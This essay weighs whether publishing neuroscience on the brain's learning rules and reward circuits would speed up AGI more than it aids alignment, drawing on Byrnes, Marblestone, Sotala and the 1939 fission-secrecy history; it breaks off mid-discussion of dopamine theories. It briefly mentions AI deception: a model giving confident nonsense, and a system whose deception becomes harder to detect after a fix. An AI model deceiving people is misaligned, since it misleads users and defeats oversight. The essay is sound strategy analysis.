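Byrnes thinks curiosity might be necessary only early in training, before a system has learned that seeking new information helps it reach its goals. Once it has learned this, a system trying to design a solar cell will look for new information anyway. He also doubts that curiosity alone would be enough, since a machine driven only by curiosity might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech, and he expects that an AGI would need something similar.

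Attention to faces is hard to classify. It helps a baby learn about people and language, which makes it part of becoming intelligent, but it may also be where affection for other people begins. A paper explaining it could help both AI developers and safety researchers. Publishing it would probably add little danger, because engineers don't need to copy the brain's mechanism. Byrnes points out that machine learning already has a substantial literature on curiosity, and that existing tools make it easy to build a program that recognizes human speech well enough.

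The line between learning and reward therefore does not match the border between two parts of the brain. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain some drives that a capable machine would need and many that it would not. Byrnes's case for openness is strongest for the unnecessary drives.

### Learning algorithms and human motives

Several objections challenge the line between findings that would speed up AI and findings that would make it safer. Byrnes wrote that the details of the brain's learning algorithms were not particularly relevant to AGI safety, but one reader disagreed. The reader wanted to know how to train a network to acquire basic goals like a human's, and thought the answer might depend on how the network learns.

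Most AI systems learn by gradient descent. The program calculates whether making each connection in the network slightly stronger or weaker would reduce the error, then adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce it. If the brain learns in a quite different way, a network trained by gradient descent might never develop human motives, even if it had a baby's experiences and a perfect copy of a baby's rewards.

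Byrnes answered that this kind of work is "endgame safety", his term for safety work that people can do only shortly before dangerous systems exist, or afterwards. He thinks that once anyone understands the brain's learning algorithms in detail, hundreds of groups will be close to building AGI. He argues that safety researchers gain nothing by bringing that moment forward, because it will come anyway and they have plenty of other work to do in the meantime.

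The reader then asked only whether the brain uses some version of gradient descent, without the details. Byrnes's reply works less well against this request, since a one-sentence fact about the brain would not put hundreds of groups within reach of AGI. The answer might still be what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. If the brain does something else, developers would learn from the answer that a different method works and is worth looking for.

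Byrnes's own theory gives a stronger reason to think that motives and learning are hard to explain separately. Marblestone gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. The shame comes largely from a negative reward generated by the hypothalamus and brainstem, but these regions have no concept of a scientist or of admiration, so something has to connect the learned idea to the innate reaction.

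Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect learned ideas to innate reactions. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learning regions and learns to predict one innate signal, such as the signal to cry or to flee. Connections from neurons whose activity helps with the prediction persist, and the others weaken. After enough experience, the Thought Assessor responds to whatever learned ideas tend to come before the innate reaction. The hypothalamus and brainstem can then use its prediction to compute a reward without representing the idea themselves. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, mostly in and around the striatum.

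If this is correct, nobody can explain human shame or kindness without explaining some learning in the striatum, and that is the kind of finding that would speed up AI. Marblestone adds that any brain-like AGI would need something like Thought Assessors to use learned concepts at all. Byrnes has published the idea anyway, although he writes little about how the cortex learns. So in practice he accepts explaining some learning when it is needed to understand motives.

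### Are innate rewards what AI lacks?

A premise in Marblestone's essay would nearly reverse Byrnes's ranking of the risks. Marblestone divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He writes that AI researchers have substantially mastered the first two, while the signals that should drive learning remain "deeply underexplored". If he is right, developers have little left to learn from the brain's learning algorithm, but neuroscience could still improve AI by explaining the brain's reward functions. Marblestone presents this as a hopeful prospect for alignment, but if training signals are what AI lacks, people who want more capable systems will want them too.

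Marblestone also explains why innate rewards matter for learning. An animal can't learn much from a reward for surviving or reproducing, because the reward would come too late. Evolution has instead produced many intermediate rewards, including some for play and exploration, which have no immediate use but help the animal practice. He writes that these rewards let animals learn useful skills within one lifetime.

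A computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) shows how a human infant could learn to follow a person's gaze. In the model, the infant starts with a simple detector for events in which one object makes another move. The cause is often a hand, so the infant learns to recognize hands. It then learns to tell where someone is looking by using an innate face detector and assuming that people tend to look toward their hands. This lets it attend to the same things as its caregiver, which helps it imitate and understand others. Without such a method, an engineer might need a great many labeled pictures to teach a machine to follow a person's gaze.

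Others also think that brains are efficient because of what is innate. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, includes a chapter on evolution by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. He notes that listing every connection in a human brain could take about 10¹⁵ bits, or more than 100,000 gigabytes, while the genome holds about one gigabyte, so it can contain only general rules for wiring a brain. Zador regards these rules as a compressed record of earlier generations' experience. He proposes giving AI systems a comparable inheritance, and the first advantage he expects is that they would need less data.

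Byrnes's classification is a partial answer to this objection. The rewards that speed up learning, such as those for curiosity and exploration, are the ones he counts as necessary for intelligence. Marblestone's essay gives no reason to think that feeling guilt would help a machine learn physics faster. But some drives serve both purposes. On Byrnes's account, circuits in the hypothalamus make an animal laugh when it detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, and researchers have found such circuits in rats by tickling them. Laughter signals to others that a fight is only play, and young animals practice fighting and fleeing through play.

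The larger disagreement is about whether AI already has a good enough learning rule. Marblestone's view assumes it does, which implies that papers on the cortex are fairly harmless and papers on innate rewards carry more of the risk. Byrnes thinks today's methods will fall short of AGI, so he sees the brain's learning algorithm as the valuable secret. Language models have kept improving with existing learning rules, which is some evidence for Marblestone's premise. But they have done so with fairly simple rewards, which suggests that developers may not need the brain's rewards either.

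### Who would use the findings?

In 2022 an AI safety writer raised a different worry, that although many insights from neuroscience could serve both safety and capabilities, more people are in a position to use them for capabilities. The writer admitted to being deeply unsure about this. If, for example, twenty people worked on making AI more powerful for each one working on making it safe, publishing a finding equally useful to each of them would add far more to capability research.

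Investors are willing to pay for brain-inspired AI. Flourish, a startup that develops AI models based on the human brain, has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company wants to build models that use much less power than language models do. One of its neuroscientists has said the company hopes to collect brain data at several scales to help discover the brain's core algorithm, which is the project Byrnes would like to come second.

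A commenter suggested that a researcher could share a discovery only with the safety community, though this might work better for theories than for practical methods. She could also keep quiet about how to build a promising type of system and publish only safety work that assumes someone will build it.

The number of engineers relative to safety researchers matters less when a finding is of little use to the engineers. Even at a company with a hundred engineers for every safety researcher, a description of the circuits behind guilt would do little to make AI more powerful. The objection therefore applies mainly to learning algorithms and drives like curiosity, which gives Byrnes another reason to separate those from other findings.

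### What the NeuroAI roadmap proposes

A chapter of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* contains the fullest plan for using the brain's rewards to make AI safer. The plan is to infer what reward functions the brain uses, put the helpful ones into AI systems, and leave out any that lead to aggression or the pursuit of power. Many human rewards have the helpful property of shrinking as a need is met. For example, water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being rewarding once they have had enough. In the standard story of a machine that pursues a harmless goal too far, an AI system turns the world into paperclips. A system that got less reward from each additional paperclip would probably stop long before then.

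Mineault and colleagues consider several ways to find these functions. Researchers could trace the circuits that feed into dopamine neurons. They could also watch what an animal chooses and infer the rewards that would explain its choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This method is limited because many different sets of rewards can explain the same behavior.

A third option is to work backwards from the prediction errors that dopamine neurons carry. Rearranging the formula for δ gives

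r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

If the bell has a value of 0.4, and the dopamine neurons signal an error of 0.6 when the juice arrives and nothing follows it, the reward must be 0.6 + 0.4 − 0 = 1. If a monkey that had already drunk its fill had the same expectation but its neurons signaled an error of −0.1, the same juice would be worth only 0.3 to it. Repeating this across many situations could reveal what the animal's brain counts as good. Real recordings are much messier, because dopamine neurons differ from one another and their signals depend on the animal's internal state and change over time.

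This method is the clearest example of the distinction Byrnes draws. A researcher could use it to learn a great deal about an animal's rewards without learning how the error changes any connection, and she would need only learning theory that is decades old.

Neuroscientists have done little of this work. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a rich literature on reinforcement learning in the brain but a sparse one on how the brain encodes its internal rewards, which supports Byrnes's complaint about the field. The main exception is research on birdsong. A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and practices it, and its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it is worse. Marblestone adds that when the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

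Another approach in the chapter has made little progress. Researchers train artificial networks on different objectives and check which network's activity looks most like the brain's, hoping to learn which objective the brain uses. For vision, scores on a leading set of tests have barely changed in six years. In one language study, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English did equally well at predicting the brain activity of people who spoke only English. The method cannot yet tell even these two objectives apart, so it offers little to safety or capabilities.

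Mineault and colleagues mention the risk that Byrnes objects to. They prefer approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability", and they warn that some ways of studying and copying the brain could increase risks. But when they evaluate the reward proposal, they list only obstacles to making it work, such as limited data and the complexity of human rewards, and do not consider whether success would also make AI more capable. They call Byrnes's work a valuable synthesis and describe his two subsystems and his hope of copying social drives, but they do not mention his argument about the order of discovery. Zador's chapter lists greater autonomy and industrial uses among the benefits of his proposal. The roadmap is for neuroscientists and people who fund AI safety, and a reader who relied on these chapters could easily miss that one of the main thinkers behind the idea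 considers half of brain theory dangerous.

### Maps of the brain

In line with his distinction, Byrnes argued in 2023 that better connectomes would be good for AI safety. A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain, which Jain and Lichtman (2026) call the "foundational blueprint of brain function". Byrnes's conclusion is unexpected because someone who feared that brain research would speed up AI might want to slow down work on connectomes.

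Byrnes's reason is that a map would reveal different things in different regions. In an adult's cortex, connection strengths mostly reflect what that person has learned. A map of them is like the final settings of a trained AI network without the program that trained it. Neuroscientists have also already published a great deal about the cortex's structure, so he thinks more maps would add little to what they know about its learning algorithm.

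In the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, he thinks the wiring is largely innate, so a map would show the mechanism itself. Researchers have rarely had reason to trace these circuits unless a disease was involved, as when obesity made hunger worth studying. Cheap maps would cover the rest. Marblestone cites a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which suggests there is a lot to find. Byrnes thinks people would still have to interpret the map and run experiments, and that it would help to know which chemical messengers each neuron makes and detects. He would prefer human maps, because human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

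The argument depends on the assumption that developers lack the cortex's learning rule and not its wiring plan. An engineer given the settings of an unfamiliar AI network would also see how its parts fit together, and might learn from that.

### The danger of partial emulations

Byrnes also favors maps because they could make whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces a particular person's mind, more achievable. Emulation could help with safety because an emulated person would start out with human values. Byrnes doubts that it can come before brain-like AGI, because researchers would have to understand the brain's algorithms to make an emulation work, and someone would use that understanding to build an AGI first. But if a complete human map were already stored on a computer, the two might arrive at nearly the same time.

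Critics of emulation research think it would do more harm than good. In the most detailed version of their argument, an emulation must get many things right, including the electrical behavior of many types of neurons and the slower changes in gene activity that allow a person to form memories and new concepts. Researchers will not solve all of these at once, so long before they can emulate a person, they will be able to emulate parts of a brain that contribute to its intelligence. AI developers will then be able to use those parts in machines that have nothing like a person's values. On this view, emulation research is harmful until it succeeds completely, and any given project will probably fall short.

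According to the same argument, several possible ways of avoiding this problem have flaws. A single project could develop a complete brain emulation in secret, but it would probably be too large and take too long to stay secret. Researchers could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but the tools for copying a whole brain would also work for copying a useful piece of cortex. They could use machine learning to fill in whatever they can't measure, but this would make the result less human and show developers how to turn part of a brain into a more powerful AI.

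The critic who makes this case claims no expertise in neuroscience. The case does not cover most ordinary brain research, which the critic thinks is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous emulations any time soon. The critic also allows that connectomics may be an exception, because it need not explain how the brain learns. The two sides are closer than they first appear, because both are more comfortable with recording a brain's wiring than with working out how to make the cortex run on a computer. Byrnes supports Eon, a company that wants to do both, but he expects its simulations to run into trouble and says he cares about the wiring map.

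### How far the maps have come

Biologists first mapped the nervous system of a worm with about 300 neurons, which they traced by hand with colored markers on photographic prints. In 2020, Google released a map of the central part of a fruit fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. There are now complete maps of a female and a male fly's brain. The male map, by the Janelia Research Campus and Google, contains more than 300 million connections, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. AI programs did most of the tracing.

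More laboratories may soon be able to do such work. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project to widen access to the methods used to make these maps. The article features Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome.

Mammalian brains are far harder to map. When *NeuroAI for AI Safety* came out in 2024, nobody had mapped a whole one. By its figures, the human cortex alone has about 100 trillion connections, more than 300,000 times as many as the male fly map. In 2023, after talking to someone in the field, Byrnes had the vague impression that mapping a whole primate brain might be possible in the 2020s and a whole human brain in the 2030s, if everything went well.

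Fly research gives some idea of how people use a complete map of a brain's wiring. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center called the mushroom body. Marblestone takes this as a hint that brains train many separate predictors, as Byrnes's theory requires. Other researchers have combined the fly's wiring with artificial networks trained on a task, and used the result to estimate each stage of processing behind particular behaviors. Mineault and colleagues suggest that similar work in mammals could help identify the brain's objectives. Doing this for a mammal's cortex would also create a partial emulation of the kind that the critics fear.

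## Does withholding a finding buy time if others will find it too?

A neuroscientist who works out part of the cortex's learning rule is probably not the only person looking for it. People in other laboratories read the same papers, and companies such as Flourish pay researchers to search for the brain's core algorithm. If she keeps quiet, someone else may well find the same thing within a few years. Byrnes concludes from this that little is lost by keeping quiet, while others conclude that there is no point in keeping quiet because the finding will come out anyway.

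### The argument for waiting

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), Byrnes objects to people who want to bring AGI closer so that they can start on the safety work that has to wait for the endgame. For example, nobody can work out what a bug in a given line of an AGI's source code would do until that code exists. Byrnes thinks everyone accepts that such work will be necessary.

Applied to an unpublished idea X, his argument has four steps.

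1. Suppose X is correct and nobody can build AGI without it. Then whoever builds AGI must find X first, so sooner or later someone will probably publish it.

2. Some alignment research depends on knowing X. People can start that research once X is public.

3. Alignment researchers have plenty of other useful work in the meantime. Byrnes points to several lists of open problems, including one of 200 projects on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

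4. Publishing X now would let the research that depends on it start earlier, but it would also bring AGI closer and leave less time for everything else. The person who knows X should therefore say nothing.

Byrnes compares hastening AGI to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years. When they woke up, they would face the same final stage of work, without whatever they could have achieved in those years.

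One reader replied that the real disagreement was about information hazards. The reader argued that engineers cannot solve a problem they are not allowed to discuss freely, and that no important secrets will remain by the final stage. Researchers might therefore make more progress by working as though that stage had already begun.

Byrnes answered with a hypothetical case in which he has some "Secret Knowledge X", which he assumes for the sake of argument is correct, and hearing it would let the reader come up with a new alignment idea. The reader wants him to share it. Byrnes proposed instead that the reader do something else productive until somebody else publishes X, and work out the alignment idea then. He also considered the possibility that DeepMind would discover X and keep it from competitors. In that case, someone on DeepMind's safety team could work out the alignment idea, and the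 company could go more slowly because its rivals would not have X.

He could also tell a safety researcher in private, but he sets this option aside because he may not know the person well, the person may be planning to publish, and keeping secrets causes its own problems. He suggests that people who want to prepare could instead plan for each possible answer. For example, someone who does not know whether the brain uses gradient descent could work out what either answer would mean for giving a machine human motives.

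The argument depends on X being necessary for AGI. If there are several ways to build AGI, developers may succeed without anyone else ever finding X. An alignment idea based on X might then be lost for good, which would matter only if the idea also applied to systems that don't use X. Even if X is necessary, the fourth step is convincing only if withholding it delays AGI by a useful amount.

### How much time silence buys

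An invented example shows what the delay depends on. Suppose AGI needs three ideas, X, Y and Z, and becomes possible as soon as all three are public. One researcher knows X today. If she says nothing, someone else will publish it in year 3. AGI becomes possible in the year T when the last idea comes out:

T = max(x, y, z)

Here x, y and z are the years in which X, Y and Z become public. Suppose Y becomes public in year 1 and Z in year 2. If she stays silent, T is max(3, 1, 2), which is 3. If she publishes at once, T is max(0, 1, 2), which is 2, so her silence delays T by a year. If Y instead becomes public in year 6 and Z in year 4, T is 6 whether or not she publishes at once.

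This changes if knowing X helps people find Y. If they would find Y in year 4.5 with X available, publishing X moves T from year 6 to year 4.5, so withholding X delays T by a year and a half.

| Invented case | AGI possible if she stays silent | AGI possible if she publishes | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y in year 1, Z in year 2 | Year 3 | Year 2 | 1 year |
| Y in year 6, Z in year 4 | Year 6 | Year 6 | None |
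| Same, but X brings Y forward to year 4.5 | Year 6 | Year 4.5 | 1.5 years |

Withholding a finding gains at most the time until someone else publishes it, however much the finding helps with other ideas. If researchers withhold finding X in year 0 and someone else publishes it in year 3, people will then know X along with everything they have learned since year 0. They will be at least as far along as they would have been in year 0 with X, so withholding it gains at most three years.

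The more ideas are missing, the less likely it is that any particular one will be the one that delays AGI. If ten are missing and each is equally likely to be found last, a given finding has a 1 in 10 chance of being the last. In the other cases, publishing it would speed up AGI only if it helped people find the rest.

Other people think of AI progress as a smooth curve instead of a list of missing ideas. Conjecture, an AI safety company, argues in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that a small increase early on has large effects later because growth is exponential. Exponential growth alone doesn't support this. Suppose capability doubles every two years and a finding raises it by 10 percent. AI then reaches any later level a little over three months sooner (2 × log₂(1.1) years), whether the finding comes out this year or next. If someone else would have published it in year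 3 anyway, the curves with and without early publication are the same from then on. An early finding has a growing effect only if it also makes later progress faster, for example by attracting investors.

### Unused computing power

Some safety researchers would prefer the key ideas to arrive early. Kaj Sotala, a former AI strategy researcher, defends this view in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* (2022). He argues that capability research will probably go more slowly now than in a future with more computing power and a better understanding of the brain. If people delay it, a lot of progress may later come in a burst too fast for alignment researchers to use what they learn.

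The worry is that computing power will keep growing while a finding is withheld. Suppose one AGI needs 100,000 chips to run. If someone discovers how to build it when the largest developer has 100,000 chips, that developer can run only one copy, and people have time to study it while more chips are made. If the discovery comes when the developer has five million chips, it can run fifty copies on the first day. AI researchers call this stock of unused computing power a computing overhang.

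*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also argues that the overhang may be smaller now than it will be later. A ban on large training runs would make it bigger, because chips would keep improving while nobody used them at full scale. The post also argues that a year during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is worth more than a year before it. On this view, a neuroscientist who hides a learning rule may delay AGI but make takeoff faster and more dangerous. Byrnes also attributes a version of the argument to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind.

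Byrnes answers that early discovery makes the transition more gradual only if something other than ideas is holding AGI back, and he doesn't think anything important is. He thinks developers already have far more computing power than they would need if they knew how to build AGI, so the overhang is already here. He admits that this is controversial. He expects some small obstacles, such as imperfect programming tools, which might delay developers by a few months today or a few weeks in ten years, but he sees none that would delay them by years.

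Byrnes also disputes Sotala's treatment of neuroscience as something that, like computing power, builds up in the background and makes a later burst of progress faster. He replies that neuroscience which helps people invent learning algorithms is itself capability research, and that Sotala could just as well have called for more of it now, to start the process sooner. He concludes that the argument depends on guessing which obstacles developers will meet and in what order, and he thinks such guesses are very unreliable.

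His answer about computing power is more persuasive for a brain-like algorithm than for a better language model. Companies have built enormous data centers for language models and could use them for a new algorithm as soon as it showed promise. Publishing the algorithm this year would not prevent that jump in scale, but it might make the jump smaller than it would be in five years, if developers keep adding chips and the algorithm can use them.

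Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a related argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a language model's answers serve as its reward. In the passage Conjecture quotes, he says that avoiding the method would have led people to underestimate AI systems for longer, making progress slower now and faster later. Conjecture objects that drawing out hidden abilities itself makes AI more capable. Christiano's argument is weaker for an unpublished theory of the cortex, because people cannot underestimate a kind of system that nobody has built. The argument would apply if a company had built one in private.

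### Is later safety work worth more?

Even without an overhang, alignment researchers may need to know how AGI will work before they can do much to make it safe. One of Sotala's readers, using made-up numbers, asked whether people would rather have ten years to prepare but know AGI's basic design only for the last two, or have six years and know the design throughout.

The answer depends on how much more researchers achieve in a year when they know the design. Count a year's work without the design as 1 and a year's work with it as w. The ten-year plan is then worth 8 + 2w and the six-year plan 6w. These are equal when w is 2, so the shorter plan is better if knowing the design more than doubles what researchers achieve in a year.

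The same method works for the invented example, counting only the years until AGI becomes possible. If Y and Z arrive in years 1 and 2, silence gives three years without X, worth 3, and publishing gives two years with it, worth 2w, so silence is better if w is below 1.5. If Y and Z arrive in years 6 and 4 and X speeds up neither, silence gives three years without X and three with it, worth 3 + 3w, while publishing gives six years with it, worth 6w, so publishing is better if w is above 1. w could hardly be less than 1, because researchers who knew X could ignore it and carry on as before.

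If w is 1.2, silence gains 0.6 of a year's work in the first case and loses 0.6 in the second. To justify silence, a researcher who considered only these two cases would need to think X was probably the missing piece. If X would bring Y forward to year 4.5, silence is worth 6.6 years' work and publishing 5.4. So for modest values of w, the argument for silence depends heavily on whether X would help people find other ideas.

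Sotala has several reasons for thinking that w is high. He gave up strategy research partly because it depended so much on what AGI would look like, and one wrong assumption could make a whole paper meaningless. He also notes that Redwood Research, a safety organization, was studying language models that did not exist before the deep learning advances of the 2010s. When InstructGPT, an early language model, could not answer a question, it replied with confident nonsense. This gave safety researchers a concrete, if mild, example of deception to study, and it gave the developers a commercial reason to fix the problem, since customers want accurate answers.

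Another reader objected that most capability research teaches people little about how AI works. The reader compared it to testing a new engine design without measuring the temperatures and pressures inside. Such a test shows whether the engine runs better or worse than expected, but not why. This is a fair criticism of much work on AI, but a correct theory of the brain would explain how a learning system works. If any capability research helps with alignment, a theory of this kind should.

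Byrnes doubts that researchers in the final stage will have as much of an advantage as people expect. They will be under pressure to finish before a less careful group deploys its own system. Hiring ten times as many people won't make them ten times as fast, because new recruits need training and some tasks can't start until others are finished. New concepts can take years to develop, and longer to win acceptance. Byrnes gives the examples of evolution and plate tectonics, which some opponents never accepted, so agreement had to wait for a new generation of scientists.

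He also argues that researchers can see a fault without knowing how to correct it. They might observe a system that reliably deceives people and respond with a change that only makes the deception harder to detect. If they needed to abandon the whole design, they would have no time to start again. Early research could have steered developers toward a safer design before they invested in another.

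These are good reasons to start alignment research early, but they do not show that researchers should start without X. Conceptual work that takes years would also benefit from having X available years in advance. The argument therefore depends heavily on Byrnes's third step, that people have enough other useful work to do.

Since 2022 that step has generally become easier to defend, because language models have given safety researchers a lot to study. But Byrnes expects AGI to work quite differently from language models, and researchers have no brain-like AGI to examine. Anyone who shares his expectations should be less sure than most that language models are a good substitute.

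### Is delay worth anything at all?

Some people reject the assumption that a delay would help. One critic told Byrnes that people worried about AI should stop asking whether their work speeds it up and ask only how to reduce the risk. Byrnes replied that having more time is one way to reduce the risk, because people can use it for safety research and for building better institutions. He agreed that a tiny acceleration might be worth accepting for a large benefit, but thought people could not judge this without considering timing.

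Others think it would be better to build AGI soon, because it could help with dangers such as war and disease, or because international politics may get worse. Someone who believes this has no reason to delay AGI by withholding a theory of reward learning. The disagreement is about how dangerous AGI would be, and facts about the brain cannot settle it.

A more modest objection is that one person's silence makes almost no difference when thousands of people are working on AI. Conjecture answers that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small contributions would quickly add up. This is true of a community deciding on a common policy, but a researcher deciding for herself still has to consider how much difference her own paper would make. In the invented example, that ranges from nothing to a year and a half.

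### Who would publish X?

Byrnes's first step assumes that the next person to find X will probably tell everyone. That was safer to assume when the leading AI companies published most of their important work. In April 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that the company had made publication harder, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included stricter vetting and more bureaucracy.

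Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a newspaper report that DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," referring to the work that introduced the design behind modern language models. The report relies on anonymous sources and concerns commercially important AI research, so it is not evidence that neuroscientists at universities have become more secretive.

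Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, touched on reward learning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours over trivial choices and made bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions may work somewhat like a value function, letting people judge how well things are going before the final result is known. When Patel asked what principles let people learn so efficiently, Sutskever said he had opinions about this, but that it was one of the machine learning ideas people no longer discuss freely.

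A neuroscientist therefore cannot assume she is the first to know X just because nobody has published it. If the leading company already has it, her paper will not help that company but may help its rivals catch up. If nobody has it and a company finds it in year 3, the company may keep it secret for years, so her silence could delay every other developer for much longer than three years.

Secrecy also weakens the argument that alignment researchers can just wait. If a company keeps the finding secret, researchers outside it may get to use it very late or never. Byrnes answers that the company's own safety team could do the work, and that a company with a secret lead would have time to be careful. This is possible, but a company may prefer to use its lead to develop products. According to Slashdot, DeepMind's publication restrictions were meant to give Google an edge.

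A six-month embargo makes much less difference. In the invented example, others would learn about X in year 3.5 instead of year 3, and Byrnes's argument would be almost as strong.

### AI systems that do research

AI may also shorten the time until someone else finds X, since it appears to be doing a growing share of AI companies' research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

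OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people decide what to study. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

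Some independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), which gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the projects rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish much, but they suggest that AI systems are better at carrying out research than at judging what it shows. Finding a theory of how the cortex learns would require a lot of judgment, but an AI system could look for one by reading published papers and running simulations, without experimenting on animals.

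If AI made all research three times as fast, others would find X in year 1 instead of year 3. In the case where Y and Z came quickly, they would arrive after four and eight months, so withholding X would cause a delay of four months instead of a year. If AI sped up only the search for X, others would still find it in year 1, but Y and Z would arrive in years 1 and 2, so withholding X would cause no delay.

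Those four months might still be valuable. One reader of *“Endgame safety” for AGI* pointed out that AI systems could do a large share of all alignment research shortly before AGI, and took this as a possible reason to hurry. Suppose three companies have the best systems now, and one of them uses its systems mainly for safety, so about a third of automated research goes to safety. If five more companies catch up over the next two years and none of them cares much about safety, the share falls to an eighth. The reader called the argument speculative, and it assumes that AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Even on the reader's assumptions, there is a reason to withhold X, because publishing it would also help the other five companies catch up.

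Some people who run AI companies now want more time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to set a pace. OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its training that August. Compared with that pause, a neuroscientist who could delay AGI by a year or two by withholding a finding would achieve a great deal. But unlike OpenAI, which knew what it was pausing, she would be guessing that her finding was correct, that AGI needed it, and that nobody at a company already had it.

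### Szilard and the neutron results

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had recently published the results that led to the discovery of fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits after absorbing a neutron. The next question was whether each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible.

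In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of a nuclear chain reaction. By early 1939 he was working in New York and feared that Germany would be first to use one in a weapon. That February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists might keep their results on neutrons out of the journals.

In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn found that each split released about two neutrons. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues, also at Columbia University, got a similar result. The two groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. Joliot-Curie's team, which had been working on the same question, published evidence of the extra neutrons in *Nature* on March 18. The French team declined to join the agreement, and the Columbia papers came out in April.

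On April 22 the French published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split, which was too high but clearly enough for a chain reaction. Two days later the chemist Paul Harteck and his colleague Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German war ministry that nuclear physics might make a far more powerful explosive possible. Germany started a uranium project that year.

Szilard's plan to keep the neutron results secret failed because the research groups were only weeks apart and one of them refused to cooperate. Any competent laboratory with the right equipment could count the neutrons once its physicists had heard about fission. A theory of how the cortex learns may be much harder to reproduce, since scientists have looked for one for decades and still do not agree on what it would contain. Rediscovery could therefore take years, but an agreement to withhold the theory could still fail if one group chose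 to publish.

A later secret, about graphite, lasted longer. Reactor designers needed a material that would slow neutrons without absorbing too many, and in 1940 Fermi's group found that graphite absorbed few enough to be promising. Szilard urged Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption in early 1941 and got a figure that was much too high, probably because his graphite was impure. The German project instead relied on heavy water, which was very scarce.

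Historians disagree about how much this held Germany back, since its project also lacked money and official support. Still, the episode shows that people looking for the same fact may get it wrong, and that a published result would have given the German researchers a reason to check. Withholding X could delay other researchers longer than expected if they were following a mistaken theory of the cortex.

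Withholding research can also reveal that it is important. By the end of 1940, American physicists were keeping most important fission research out of the journals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading ones had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union build one. Nobody would notice if one neuroscientist withheld a paper, but if a whole group of well-known theorists suddenly stopped writing about the cortex, developers could infer that it was worth studying.

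## What does withholding cost?

Walther Bothe's mistake about graphite went uncorrected partly because the physicists who had a better figure did not publish it. A researcher who withholds her theory takes a similar risk, because the people who could find a mistake in it won't see it.

When a researcher withholds a theory with a mistake in it, the harm depends on what she does next. If she sets the theory aside and works on something else, the mistake does little harm, and Byrnes counts this as a point in favor of waiting. It does more harm if she designs rewards for a future AGI around the theory, or gives it privately to a few safety researchers who do, because those designs would contain the same mistake.

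### A dispute over dopamine

The theory that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors has survived decades of testing, but neuroscientists are still finding problems with it. One rival theory, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In the standard theory, an animal that hears a bell estimates how much juice will follow, whereas in ANCCR, an animal that gets juice learns whether a bell came before it.

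These can give very different answers. Suppose a bell rings 100 times, juice follows 10 of the rings, and juice never comes without a bell. Looking forward, a ring has a 10 percent chance of bringing juice. Looking backward, 100 percent of the juice came after a ring. According to ANCCR, the animal stores the backward figure and uses Bayes' rule to get the forward one:

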